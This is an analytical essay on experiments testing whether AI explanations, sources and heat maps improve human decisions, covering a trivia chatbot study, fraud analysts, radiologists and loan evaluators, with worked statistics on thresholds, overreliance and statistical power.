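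Participants found explanations for wrong answers about as convincing as explanations for right ones. When Theta gave no sources, they rated its justifications at 5.51 out of 7 for wrong answers and 5.52 for right answers. Explanations also made people more confident, even when Theta was wrong.

Sources were more useful because they raised accuracy both when Theta was right and when it was wrong. The gain was only 1.7 points when Theta was right and also gave an explanation.

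### How often the AI must be right

Theta gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. A real chatbot would usually be right more than half the time, so an explanation would more often support a right answer. Readers can use the figures in the table to estimate when explanations would do more good than harm.

Let *a* be the share of answers the AI gets right, *g* the accuracy people gain from an explanation when it is right, and *l* the accuracy they lose when it is wrong. Then:

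change in overall accuracy = *a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *l*

This is zero when *a* = *l* / (*g* + *l*). Without sources, *g* is 11.0 points and *l* is 4.6, so explanations raise overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 29% of the time. With sources, *g* is 6.5 and *l* is 8.7, so the AI must be right more than about 57% of the time for explanations to raise it.

The next table applies the same results to three levels of AI accuracy.

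| What the reply contains | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 44.5% | 53.6% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 47.7% | 59.9% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 52.6% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 51.5% | 62.9% | 74.2% |

When the AI is right 50% of the time, people do best with sources alone. At 70% and 90%, they do best with both, but they would do even better by accepting every answer without reading anything else. If the designer could provide only one of the two, sources would be the better choice when the AI is right less than about 75% of the time.

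All of this assumes that people would react to each answer the same way however often the AI was wrong, which is doubtful. Someone who has used a chatbot for months and rarely caught a mistake may stop checking its answers, while someone it has just misled may start to ignore it. Participants in this experiment had no chance to learn from experience in this way, because the researchers never told them which answers were right. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, warn more generally that the design of an experiment can bias people's decisions and so change the measured effect of giving them a prediction. To test the assumption, researchers would have to randomly assign people to AIs with different error rates.

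Chance alone could also have shifted each threshold by roughly 30 percentage points in either direction, and the experiment does not reliably show that the two differ. They were calculated as if all errors were equally harmful. If being persuaded of a wrong answer did three times as much harm as missing a right one, the threshold would rise to about 56% without sources and 80% with them.

### Questions that most people get wrong

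The choice of questions may matter even more. Kim and colleagues wanted questions whose answers people didn't already know, so they took 32 facts from two *Weird But True* books by National Geographic Kids, tried them on 50 people and kept the 12 questions that fewer than half answered correctly. But people who don't know the answer to a two-choice question should get it right about half the time, so lower scores suggest a shared misconception. For instance, most people presumably think gorillas have far more hairs per square inch than humans, when the density is similar.

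As a result, Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. When Theta gave no explanation or sources, participants agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. Explanations therefore had more room to increase agreement with right answers than with wrong ones.

On questions where most people lean towards the right answer, this could be reversed. Suppose an explanation without sources adds 11 points to agreement with an answer people find implausible and 4.6 points to agreement with one they find plausible, whether or not the answer is correct. Explanations would then raise accuracy by 4.6 points when the AI was right and lower it by 11 points when it was wrong. The threshold would be 11 / 15.6, or about 71%, instead of 29%. Nobody has tested this with Theta's replies, but the calculation shows how much the result could depend on the questions.

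Some of the answers counted as correct are also debatable. According to the answer key, our eyes have more than a million moving parts. In its explanation, ChatGPT wrote that each component "may not be a moving part per se". A participant who rejected that explanation as nonsense would have lost a point.

### Contradictions and clicks

Random assignment supports Kim and colleagues' comparisons of replies with and without explanations, and with and without sources, but not two other results they report.

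After preparing the texts, the researchers found unplanned contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. One explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent (*p* = 0.002).

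The contradictions may have made people suspicious, but the three questions could also have been easier for other reasons. The researchers asked the same questions without explanations, so they could have checked whether people were less likely to accept the wrong answer in that case too, but they did not report this comparison.

Even if the contradictions did help, they may have done so by giving away the right answer. Another explanation included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, along with figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. A reader who noticed these figures could answer the question from them alone. A contradiction about a side issue might not help. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers. To find out, researchers could write a consistent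 and a contradictory version of every explanation and randomly assign which one each person sees.

The researchers randomised whether links appeared, but participants chose whether to open them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who saw links but didn't open them were right 24.2% of the time. People who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time and gave Theta's wrong answer the other 63%. Some of the difference in accuracy may be due to the kind of person who opens links, or to doubts they already had about that answer.

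People checked sources far more often in the think-aloud sessions, doing so in 30 of the 47 cases where ChatGPT provided them. This may be partly because they were thinking aloud in front of a researcher. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants could open the evidence on the same page, and only 3 of the 208 never did. That suggests convenience matters, although the studies also differed in their tasks and participants.

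Warren and colleagues randomised who saw explanations, so their experiment provides better evidence on whether explanations discourage checking. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% of those who saw the two kinds of explanation tested. Kim and colleagues found a much smaller, non-significant difference in the same direction.

Warren and colleagues also found no significant effect of explanations on overreliance. Participants used the AI's wrong predictions 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with one that justified the verdict and 32.1% with one about the AI's uncertainty. They conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have the evidence at hand. But they chose a sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed one as small as Kim and colleagues found. Their participants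 could also choose to do more research without deciding that the AI was wrong, which makes the overreliance rates in the two experiments hard to compare.

### What people wrote afterwards

At the end of the experiment, Kim and colleagues asked participants why they had given answers different from Theta's, if they had. They sorted the replies into themes:

| Reason for departing from Theta's answer | Participants who gave it |
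|---|---|
| The sources conflicted with the answer | 45 |
| There were no sources | 29 |
| There was no explanation | 28 |
| The response contradicted itself | 19 |

Some comments give details that a record of answers and clicks would miss. Several people mentioned the Brazil question, and one worked out that the country's share was closer to 50% than to the 66% that two thirds would require, so at least some participants noticed the contradiction and used it. Another wrote that without links, "my gut was my best answer", which suggests that a missing source can leave people guessing as well as make them suspicious.

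However, the question covered only disagreement. People who had followed Theta every time had nothing to report, so the comments are little help in understanding why people accept wrong answers, the problem the researchers most wanted to solve. Participants also wrote their comments after eight questions and a memory test, and had to sum up several decisions in one to three sentences. People who are required to give a reason have to come up with one, as Ericsson and Simon pointed out, and the reason that sounds most sensible may not be the one that mattered. A person might have rejected an unexplained answer because it sounded wrong, and later remembered mainly that it had no explanation.

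The comments about missing explanations at least fit the experimental results. Averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers, participants departed from Theta 28% of the time without an explanation and 21% of the time with one. The comments about missing sources fit less well, since participants departed from Theta 23% of the time without sources and 25% of the time with them. When Theta was wrong and departing would have helped, they also departed less often without sources.

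The 29 people could still have been right about themselves despite these averages, since they were less than a tenth of the sample. Each had answered four questions with sources and four without, so the researchers could have checked whether they actually disagreed with Theta more often when sources were missing. They could also have checked whether the 45 people who mentioned conflicting sources had opened any.

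The fact-checking experiment gives a clearer reason for caution. After each decision, Warren and colleagues asked participants which information they had used. People in the group without explanations said they had used the "AI explanation" in 34% of their decisions, although it only repeated the AI's verdict and the AI's level of certainty. They may have meant the verdict itself, in which case their answers do not measure the use of explanations. One participant reported siding with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

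Comments that people write while they are still working on a question depend less on memory. Kim and colleagues also let participants write a follow-up question after each of Theta's replies, but participants never received an answer. The researchers analysed 200 of these questions. In 61%, people asked for related information, such as the best time of year to dive at a sunken city. They asked for sources or explanations in 28.5% and expressed doubt or disagreement in 14.5%. Some questions counted in more than one group. People pointed out a contradiction in an explanation in only 1.5% of the questions.

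Participants wrote a follow-up question 71% of the time when Theta gave a correct answer alone, and 13% of the time when it added an explanation and sources. However, asking for a source takes little effort in such an experiment, and most participants did not open the links they were given.

### What counts as a mistake

Kim and colleagues describe participants who followed a wrong answer as overreliant, which suggests that these people should have known better. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that such experiments often cannot show this. In their view, researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information for an ideal decision-maker to find the best choice. They published the paper in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*.

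For example, someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has made a sensible choice, even if the day stays dry. To judge that choice, we need to know what the forecast was and how much the person minds getting wet or carrying an umbrella. Similarly, participants in an experiment need to know what they can choose, how the researchers will score them, and how likely each outcome is given what they see.

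Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published from 2018 to 2021. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Deciding what is enough takes some judgment. In a January 2024 blog post, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, Hullman had reported a count of 6 of 35 for the same set of 46 studies.

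The later Theta experiment has the same gap. Theta was right half the time, but participants knew only that it could make mistakes and used technology similar to ChatGPT's.

This affects what a sensible person would do. Suppose someone is right with probability *b*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and they make their mistakes independently. If they disagree about a question with two possible answers, the chance that the person is right is:

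*b*(1 − *a*) / (*b*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)*a*)

A participant who is 70% sure of her answer and assumes that Theta is right 90% of the time should follow Theta when it disagrees with her, because the chance that her own answer is right is then 0.07 / 0.34, or about 21%. If she knew that Theta was right only 50% of the time, the chance would be 70%, and she should keep her own answer. If she followed Theta in the first case and its answer was wrong, the researchers would count her as overreliant, although she had reasoned correctly from a reasonable assumption.

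The choice of questions makes the standard even stranger. An ideal decision-maker who knew that most people got each question wrong would have good reason to distrust her own first impression, but no participant could have known to do so.

The criticism applies most strongly to replies that contained only an answer. When an explanation gave the two population figures for Brazil, a reader could see that the answer was wrong without knowing how often Theta made mistakes. Links also let people check answers.

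In the blog post, Hullman argues against leaving out a chatbot's error rate for the sake of realism, even though real users don't know it either. She says people bring different goals and beliefs to an experiment than to daily life, and there is no reason to think their guesses in an experiment closely imitate real behaviour. That is a fair objection to using such an experiment to judge people's reasoning, but a designer may only want to know whether an explanation leads to more right answers. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the people who accepted a wrong answer were being unreasonable.

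Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can still show that one display leads to more accurate decisions than another, so their criticism does not invalidate the differences found between Theta's replies. "Overreliance" is also an acceptable name for how often people follow wrong answers, as long as nobody treats the rate as a measure of how badly those people reasoned.

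In a later paper, *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) suggest how to separate poor reasoning from a lack of information. They propose judging an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a specific task, and they distinguish the best improvement anyone could achieve with the available information from the improvement people actually achieve. They also prove that an explanation computed from an AI's inputs and prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has the inputs. Its value to real people is that it can help them use information they would otherwise miss.

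In the Theta experiment, adding an explanation raised overall accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7% when answers had no sources, but lowered it from 52.6% to 51.5% when they did. The researchers did not calculate the best achievable accuracy. With sources, it was probably far above 52.6%, since the linked pages were mostly accurate and most participants never opened one. Without sources, readers may have had no way to detect a wrong answer if its explanation was consistent.

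A follow-up experiment could address the criticism and the doubts about the thresholds. Researchers could use questions of varied difficulty, pay people for right answers, and randomly assign them to a chatbot that is right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Half of each group would learn the chatbot's accuracy in advance. Comparing the informed and uninformed halves would show how much overreliance comes from not knowing how often the chatbot is wrong.

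## Tests with working fraud analysts on real cases

Fraud analysts decide whether to accept card payments, often with access to an AI's risk score. Two teams tested whether explanations of that score help. Both used the same three professional analysts and past payments to the same large online retailer. The experiments predate ChatGPT. Unlike the Theta experiment, which used trivia questions, they had experts do the real task, which is the most realistic of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation.

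The retailer's AI, a random forest, gave each payment a score from 0 to 1,000. The system approved payments below 500, rejected those above 617 and sent the rest to analysts, who therefore worked mostly on cases where the AI's predictions were uncertain. The analysts could see details such as the addresses, the items ordered and the card's history.

The explanations listed the six features that most influenced the score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. Three methods produced these lists: a version of SHAP; TreeInterpreter, which follows a case through the branches of the decision trees; and LIME, which fits a simple model to the AI's predictions for slightly altered versions of the case.

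### The 2021 experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested fraud analysts on 1,300 payments, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then also the AI's score, and finally an explanation as well.

| What analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
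| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |

The score seems to have made the analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seem to have restored most of the lost accuracy. The evidence is weak. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 51% (*p* = 0.08) was significant only because the researchers set their threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. No explanation led to significantly higher accuracy than the score alone.

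The reported rates also imply that fraud made up 46% of the payments in the data-only condition and 53% in the score condition. Because the analysts approved most payments, the larger share of fraud in the score condition lowered their accuracy. If the shares had been equal, accuracy would have dropped by about 7 points instead of 11.

Tests with fraud analysts still need a condition that shows the model's score without an explanation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians made predictions about lung cancer patients, first alone and then with a model and SHAP explanations. Their accuracy in predicting whether the disease would be controlled rose from 57% to 65%, but the model's predictions alone might have produced that gain.

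### What the second team changed

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, thought that the earlier experiment differed too much from the analysts' actual work. They gave the analysts payments they had not seen before and changed the design in several ways:

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
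| Share of fraud | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Analysts' options | Accept or decline | Accept, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy | Revenue lost through mistakes |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features, or irrelevant ones |
| Questions after each decision | Only about explanations | The same in every condition |
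| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts |

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a retailer loses more by approving a fraudulent payment than by rejecting a legitimate one of the same size. After studying the data and consulting the analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues set the cost of approving fraud at three times the payment. They assumed that a rejected customer would abandon the purchase half the time and leave for good 10% of the time, and that a customer's future business was worth three times the current payment. Rejecting a legitimate payment therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.8 times its value. Their measure, percent dollar regret, is:

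revenue lost = (3 × approved fraud + 0.8 × rejected legitimate payments) / (4 × all legitimate payments)

All three quantities are in dollars. The 4 in the denominator stands for the sale itself plus the customer's future business.

Suppose 100 payments of $100 include 15 frauds. Approving them all would be 85% accurate and lose $4,500 of a possible $34,000, or 13.2%. Rejecting them all would be 15% accurate and lose $6,800, or 20%. The analysts' accuracy was below 85% in every condition, which is worse than approving everything, but their work was worth doing when measured by revenue.

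| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments rejected | Passed to a senior analyst | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
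| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time, the score made the analysts faster (*p* = 0.0001) and more accurate (*p* = 0.03). Most of the 28 seconds saved per payment seems to come from Amarasinghe and colleagues' assumption that each payment passed to a senior analyst took ten extra minutes. The share of payments passed on fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of those seconds.

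Compared with the score alone, explanations did not significantly reduce lost revenue or improve accuracy, and those from SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down. Explanations also made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27 to 36% with explanations.

The irrelevant explanations listed features such as whether the amount contained a 4. The analysts rated the information in both placebo conditions much lower than the real explanations, so they noticed the difference. But they lost about as much revenue with the placebos as with the real explanations.

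### How far the conclusion changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusions drastically different from those of the earlier experiment. This is true of the score, which lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022, but less true of explanations. Neither experiment found reliable evidence that explanations led to better decisions than the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that it was not.

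Adjusting the 2021 results for the new mix of cases doesn't reproduce the reversal. If the analysts had made mistakes at their 2021 rates on a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been 77% with data only, 72% with the score alone and 78 to 80% with explanations. The score alone also comes last when the 2022 costs are applied to those rates, if all payments have the same value. Either the analysts worked differently in the second experiment, or chance affected one or both results.

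Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts used to seeing little fraud may do badly when half the payments are fraudulent. That is plausible, but the team changed many things at once in the second experiment, and the analysts had also had more practice by then. The results show that the earlier pattern was fragile, but not which change removed it.

Because the experiment used the actual fraud rate, a condition with 500 payments contained only about 75 frauds, compared with about 150 in each explanation condition in 2021. The analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38 to 41% with the three real explanations. With so few frauds, chance could easily produce this gap. The explanations could also have made analysts miss more fraud, the most expensive kind of mistake, but the experiment is too small to show whether they did.

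### Three people and 3,500 decisions

The 2022 experiment collected 3,500 decisions from three analysts. The team randomly assigned payments to the seven conditions, but it could not randomly assign analysts because there were too few of them.

A result based on many decisions may still apply only to the people who made them. Suppose explanations change different analysts' accuracy by different amounts, and let *s* be the standard deviation of that effect across the profession. If *n* analysts judge *N* payments in each condition with an accuracy of about *p*, the standard error of the average effect is:

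standard error = √(*s*² / *n* + 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

More payments reduce only the second term. The table shows the standard error if *s* is 6 percentage points (an invented figure) and *p* is 82%.

| | 500 payments per condition | 5,000 payments per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 analysts | 4.2 points | 3.5 points |
| 30 analysts | 2.7 points | 1.3 points |

Ten times as many analysts would reduce the standard error more than ten times as many payments. Treating all the decisions as independent would leave out the first term and give a standard error of 2.4 points for three analysts and 500 payments. The uncertainty is larger than even the standard error of 4.2 points suggests, because researchers would have to estimate *s* from three people, and a 95% confidence interval would extend about 18 points in each direction.

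The interviews suggest that the analysts differed in how they used explanations. One stopped using them when they made no sense, and then worked much faster. Another read them carefully and double-checked them. A different group of three analysts might not have included anyone who ignored the explanations.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated their analysis with statistical controls for each analyst and got the same results. The controls account for one analyst being generally slower or more accurate than another, but they can't show how explanations would affect analysts who did not take part. This limitation matters less for the organisation that employed the three analysts, because they were its entire staff for this work. It could reasonably use the results to decide what to put on their screens.

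With more participants, researchers can use a mixed-effects model, which treats both the people and the cases as samples from larger populations. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) does this with separate terms for the clinician and the patient case. To support a conclusion about the profession, the model must also let the effect of the AI vary from person to person. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise decisions, decision-makers or whole groups of decision-makers, and it counts people and decisions separately, which a headline figure of 3,500 decisions does not do.

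The order of the conditions is another problem. In both experiments, all three analysts started with the data, then received the score, then the explanations. They may have become faster with the score simply because they had practised. In 2022, SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore such lists by the time they saw the placebos.

### Heat maps for factory workers and radiologists

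*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that explanations can help experts. It reports two preregistered experiments. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory checked 200 photographs of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 radiologists in the United States checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI's score, and a randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heat map of the suspicious areas.

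| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective items people reject and the share of faultless items they approve, so someone who approved everything would score 50%. Both improvements were significant (*p* = 0.001 for the workers and 0.01 for the radiologists), and heat maps did not slow people down. The researchers compared people's overall scores instead of treating 9,600 judgments of circuit boards as independent, so these results are much better evidence about people than the fraud experiments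 are.

The evidence on catching the AI's mistakes is weaker. Judging from its reported accuracy, the AI was wrong on only 5 of the 200 boards and 5 of the 50 X-rays. Unlike the fraud experiments, which tested few people on many cases, these tested many people but included few AI mistakes. The radiologists with heat maps also overruled wrong predictions slightly less often than those without. Their gain came from following correct predictions more often, mainly by raising fewer false alarms.

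The factory workers' task was quite different from fraud detection. If a heat map marks a missing component, a worker can check that spot against the reference photograph of a faultless board. A fraud analyst can confirm that an address is new, but this doesn't show that the payment is fraudulent, because many honest customers have new addresses. The fraud analysts also saw only payments that the AI was unsure about, while the factory workers saw everything from obvious to difficult cases.

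When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with crowd workers, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. They argue that explanations help experts compare the AI's reasoning with their own knowledge, but much of the benefit may come from showing people where to look, which requires little expertise.

Heat maps do not help with every visual task. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

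### Explanations in daily work

None of these experiments affected a real payment, product or patient. The fraud analysts said they reviewed the payments as they would at work, but one found the experiment much less stressful because there were fewer to review. They also lacked the regular feedback on their mistakes that they get at work, which might have taught them to use the explanations better.

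The most relevant recent field experiments took place in lending. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had loan evaluators work with an algorithm under four conditions, with limited or rich information about applicants and with or without the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, though the gain varied by condition. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explained that seeing the reasons helped evaluators choose the right cases to disagree on, without making them disagree much more often. They noticed when the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed to contradict each other, much as some of Theta's readers noticed contradictions in its explanations.

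Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, tested explanations in a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. When human evaluators had both extensive information and explanations, their decisions led to a significantly lower default rate than the algorithm's alone. With only one of the two, they added no value. The fraud analysts also had extensive information, but explanations did not help them, so the amount of information can't be the only reason the results differ.

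The best-documented test of explanations in routine use over months is an older field experiment, reported in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024). It ran at a public employment service in the European Union from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors had to assess each newly registered person's risk of being unemployed for a year or more. An AI rated the risk as low, medium or high, and counsellors could replace its rating with their own. At three job centres, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and the probability behind it. At three others, 79 counsellors also saw six features selected by SHAP. In December 2021, the researchers checked who had remained unemployed.

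Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation included a feature whose listed effect was the opposite of what they believed. For example, a counsellor might expect a college degree to lower the risk but see it listed as raising the risk. Wan and colleagues think this conflict distracts counsellors from other relevant features. The features shown depended on the job seeker, so a fair test has to compare these cases with similar ones at the centres without explanations.

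The researchers randomly assigned whole centres, so in one important respect the sample size is six. Three centres can be chosen from six in only 20 ways. Even if all three centres with explanations had done worse than all three without, chance alone would produce a split that extreme, in one direction or the other, 2 times in 20. Local differences between job centres could also affect the results. The pandemic began partway through the experiment and changed the job market that counsellors were trying to predict.

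Randomising people within each workplace avoids part of this problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a trial that the clinic operator Penda ran this way from January to April 2025. A random half of the clinicians at each clinic got an AI tool that commented on their decisions during live care. The trial compared having the tool with not having it, so it can't isolate the effect of explanations. To do that, researchers could give everyone the tool but show its reasons to only a random half of the people in each workplace. Colleagues might still tell each other what they had seen.

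Researchers who followed clinicians at work also found that slow computer systems were delaying the AI's feedback for many of them, a problem that testing before the launch had missed. A laboratory experiment would have shown everyone the feedback on time.

Companies and clinics can rarely publish the records behind such studies. Amarasinghe and colleagues withheld the retailer's name and filled their published screenshots with invented payments. Other researchers can check the calculations, but they can't examine the payments the analysts got wrong to see whether an explanation misled them.

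## One experiment reported twice, and what pooled studies add

Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts had conflicting results. In a separate case, Ruth Cohen, Lu Feng, Ayala Bloch and Sarit Kraus drew different conclusions from the same set of experiments. Their April 2026 preprint, *The Persuasion Paradox*, stated that "fluent explanations systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". On 18 August they posted a revision, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, which concludes that "no single support strategy is universally effective". SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) compares the two versions and gives the main results.

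### Visual puzzles and law school questions

Cohen and colleagues recruited participants, mostly people with a scientific or technical background, through university mailing lists and paid them a bonus for each right answer. Some solved RAVEN puzzles by choosing the shape that completes a pattern. Others answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heat map. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose when they saw the explanation. The explanation always came last, so some of the added confidence may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time.

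The other two experiments were between-subjects. One divided 100 people into five groups for the puzzles. The group without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with different kinds of AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%. In the other, 80 people in four groups answered ten LSAT questions with an AI that was right on 60% of them. Accuracy was 48.5% with the AI's answer alone, 47.0% with a stated probability that the answer was right, 55.5% with an explanation written by experts and 72.5% with one written by a language model.

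The table compares the language model's explanations with stated probabilities. The figures without a decimal follow from the others, which also imply that the AI was right on 60% of the puzzles.

| | Puzzles, explanation | Puzzles, probability | LSAT, explanation | LSAT, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 84.2% | 75.8% | 89% | 55% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 16.2% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 35.0% |
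| Correct overall | 57% | 60.5% | 72.5% | 47.0% |

The April title fits the puzzle results, in which people given explanations corrected fewer than half as many of the AI's mistakes as people given none. On the LSAT questions, however, the explanation group corrected more mistakes, so the explanations did not simply persuade people to agree with the AI. Still, about four fifths of that group's overall lead came from questions the AI had answered correctly.

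SmarterArticles suggests that readers can check an LSAT explanation against the passage, while a verbal account of a visual pattern takes a lot of work to check. This is plausible, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the task, the AI model and the style of explanation all changed between the experiments. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an earlier study that included LSAT questions, found that explanations made people rely more on the AI even when it was wrong, so being able to reread the passage may not be enough to prevent this.

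The 37.5% is also surprisingly high, given that people working alone solved only 24.6%. Seeing a probability can help people decide when to doubt the AI, but it can't help them solve the puzzle. Perhaps the puzzles the AI got wrong were easier than average for people, or this group happened to include some good puzzle solvers. The success rate of the group without AI on those same puzzles would help show which.

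### What p = .055 means

The revised paper reports that the four kinds of support did not differ significantly in how often people corrected the AI's mistakes on the puzzles (*p* = .055). If all four were equally good, differences at least as large as those observed would occur in about 5.5% of such experiments. A *p*-value of .049 would have been almost equally strong evidence but would have counted as significant, and the paper might then have kept its original title.

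The probability that the kinds of support are equally good depends partly on how plausible a difference was to begin with, so it is not the same as the *p*-value. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas at the 5% significance level, 10 of the ideas are right, and each experiment has a 40% chance of detecting a real effect. They will get about 4 significant results from the right ideas and 4 or 5 from the 90 wrong ones, so about half of their significant findings will be false, rather than 5%.

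The result of *p* = .055 also does not show that the kinds of support are equally good. An experiment with 20 people in each group can easily miss a substantial difference, and Cohen and colleagues had not calculated in advance how many participants they needed.

The test also covered all four groups at once, whereas the striking comparison is between the groups that corrected the most and the fewest mistakes. The published percentages fit 30 and 13 corrected mistakes out of 80 in those groups (20 people per group, with four wrong AI answers each). Even if every group had a true rate of 27% and all 80 cases in each group were independent, the highest and lowest rates would differ by about 10 percentage points on average by chance.

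A direct test of 13 out of 80 against 30 out of 80 gives *p* ≈ .002. This overstates the strength of the evidence, because someone picked out the two extremes after seeing the results and because the test treats 80 answers from 20 people as if they came from 80 people.

### Eighty mistakes and twenty people

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates in two groups and *p̄* is their average, the number of independent cases needed in each group is:

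*n* = (1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 16.2% and 37.5%, *n* is about 67. Only cases where the AI is wrong count, because people can't correct an answer that is already right.

Eighty cases would therefore be enough if they were independent, but people differ in how good they are at puzzles and how readily they defer to an AI. Someone who corrects one mistake is more likely to correct the next. If each person supplies *m* cases and the correlation between one person's cases is *r*, researchers need more cases by a factor of:

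1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

The table applies this to four mistakes per person.

| Correlation between one person's cases | Cases needed per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 67 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 88 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 128 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 168 | 42 |
| 1 (each person corrects all four or none) | 268 | 67 |

Twenty people per group would be enough only if the correlation were below about 0.06. With a correlation of 0.3, the 80 cases would contain as much information as 42 independent ones, and the results would be compatible with probabilities having a true advantage of 3 to 40 percentage points. As with the fraud analysts, recruiting more people would help more than showing each person more AI mistakes.

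Even 32 or 42 people may be too few. Surprising results from small experiments attract attention partly because chance has made them larger, so a repeat experiment will often find a smaller gap. If the true gap were half the reported one, researchers would need about 270 independent cases per group, four times as many as the reported gap would require.

### Combining many experiments

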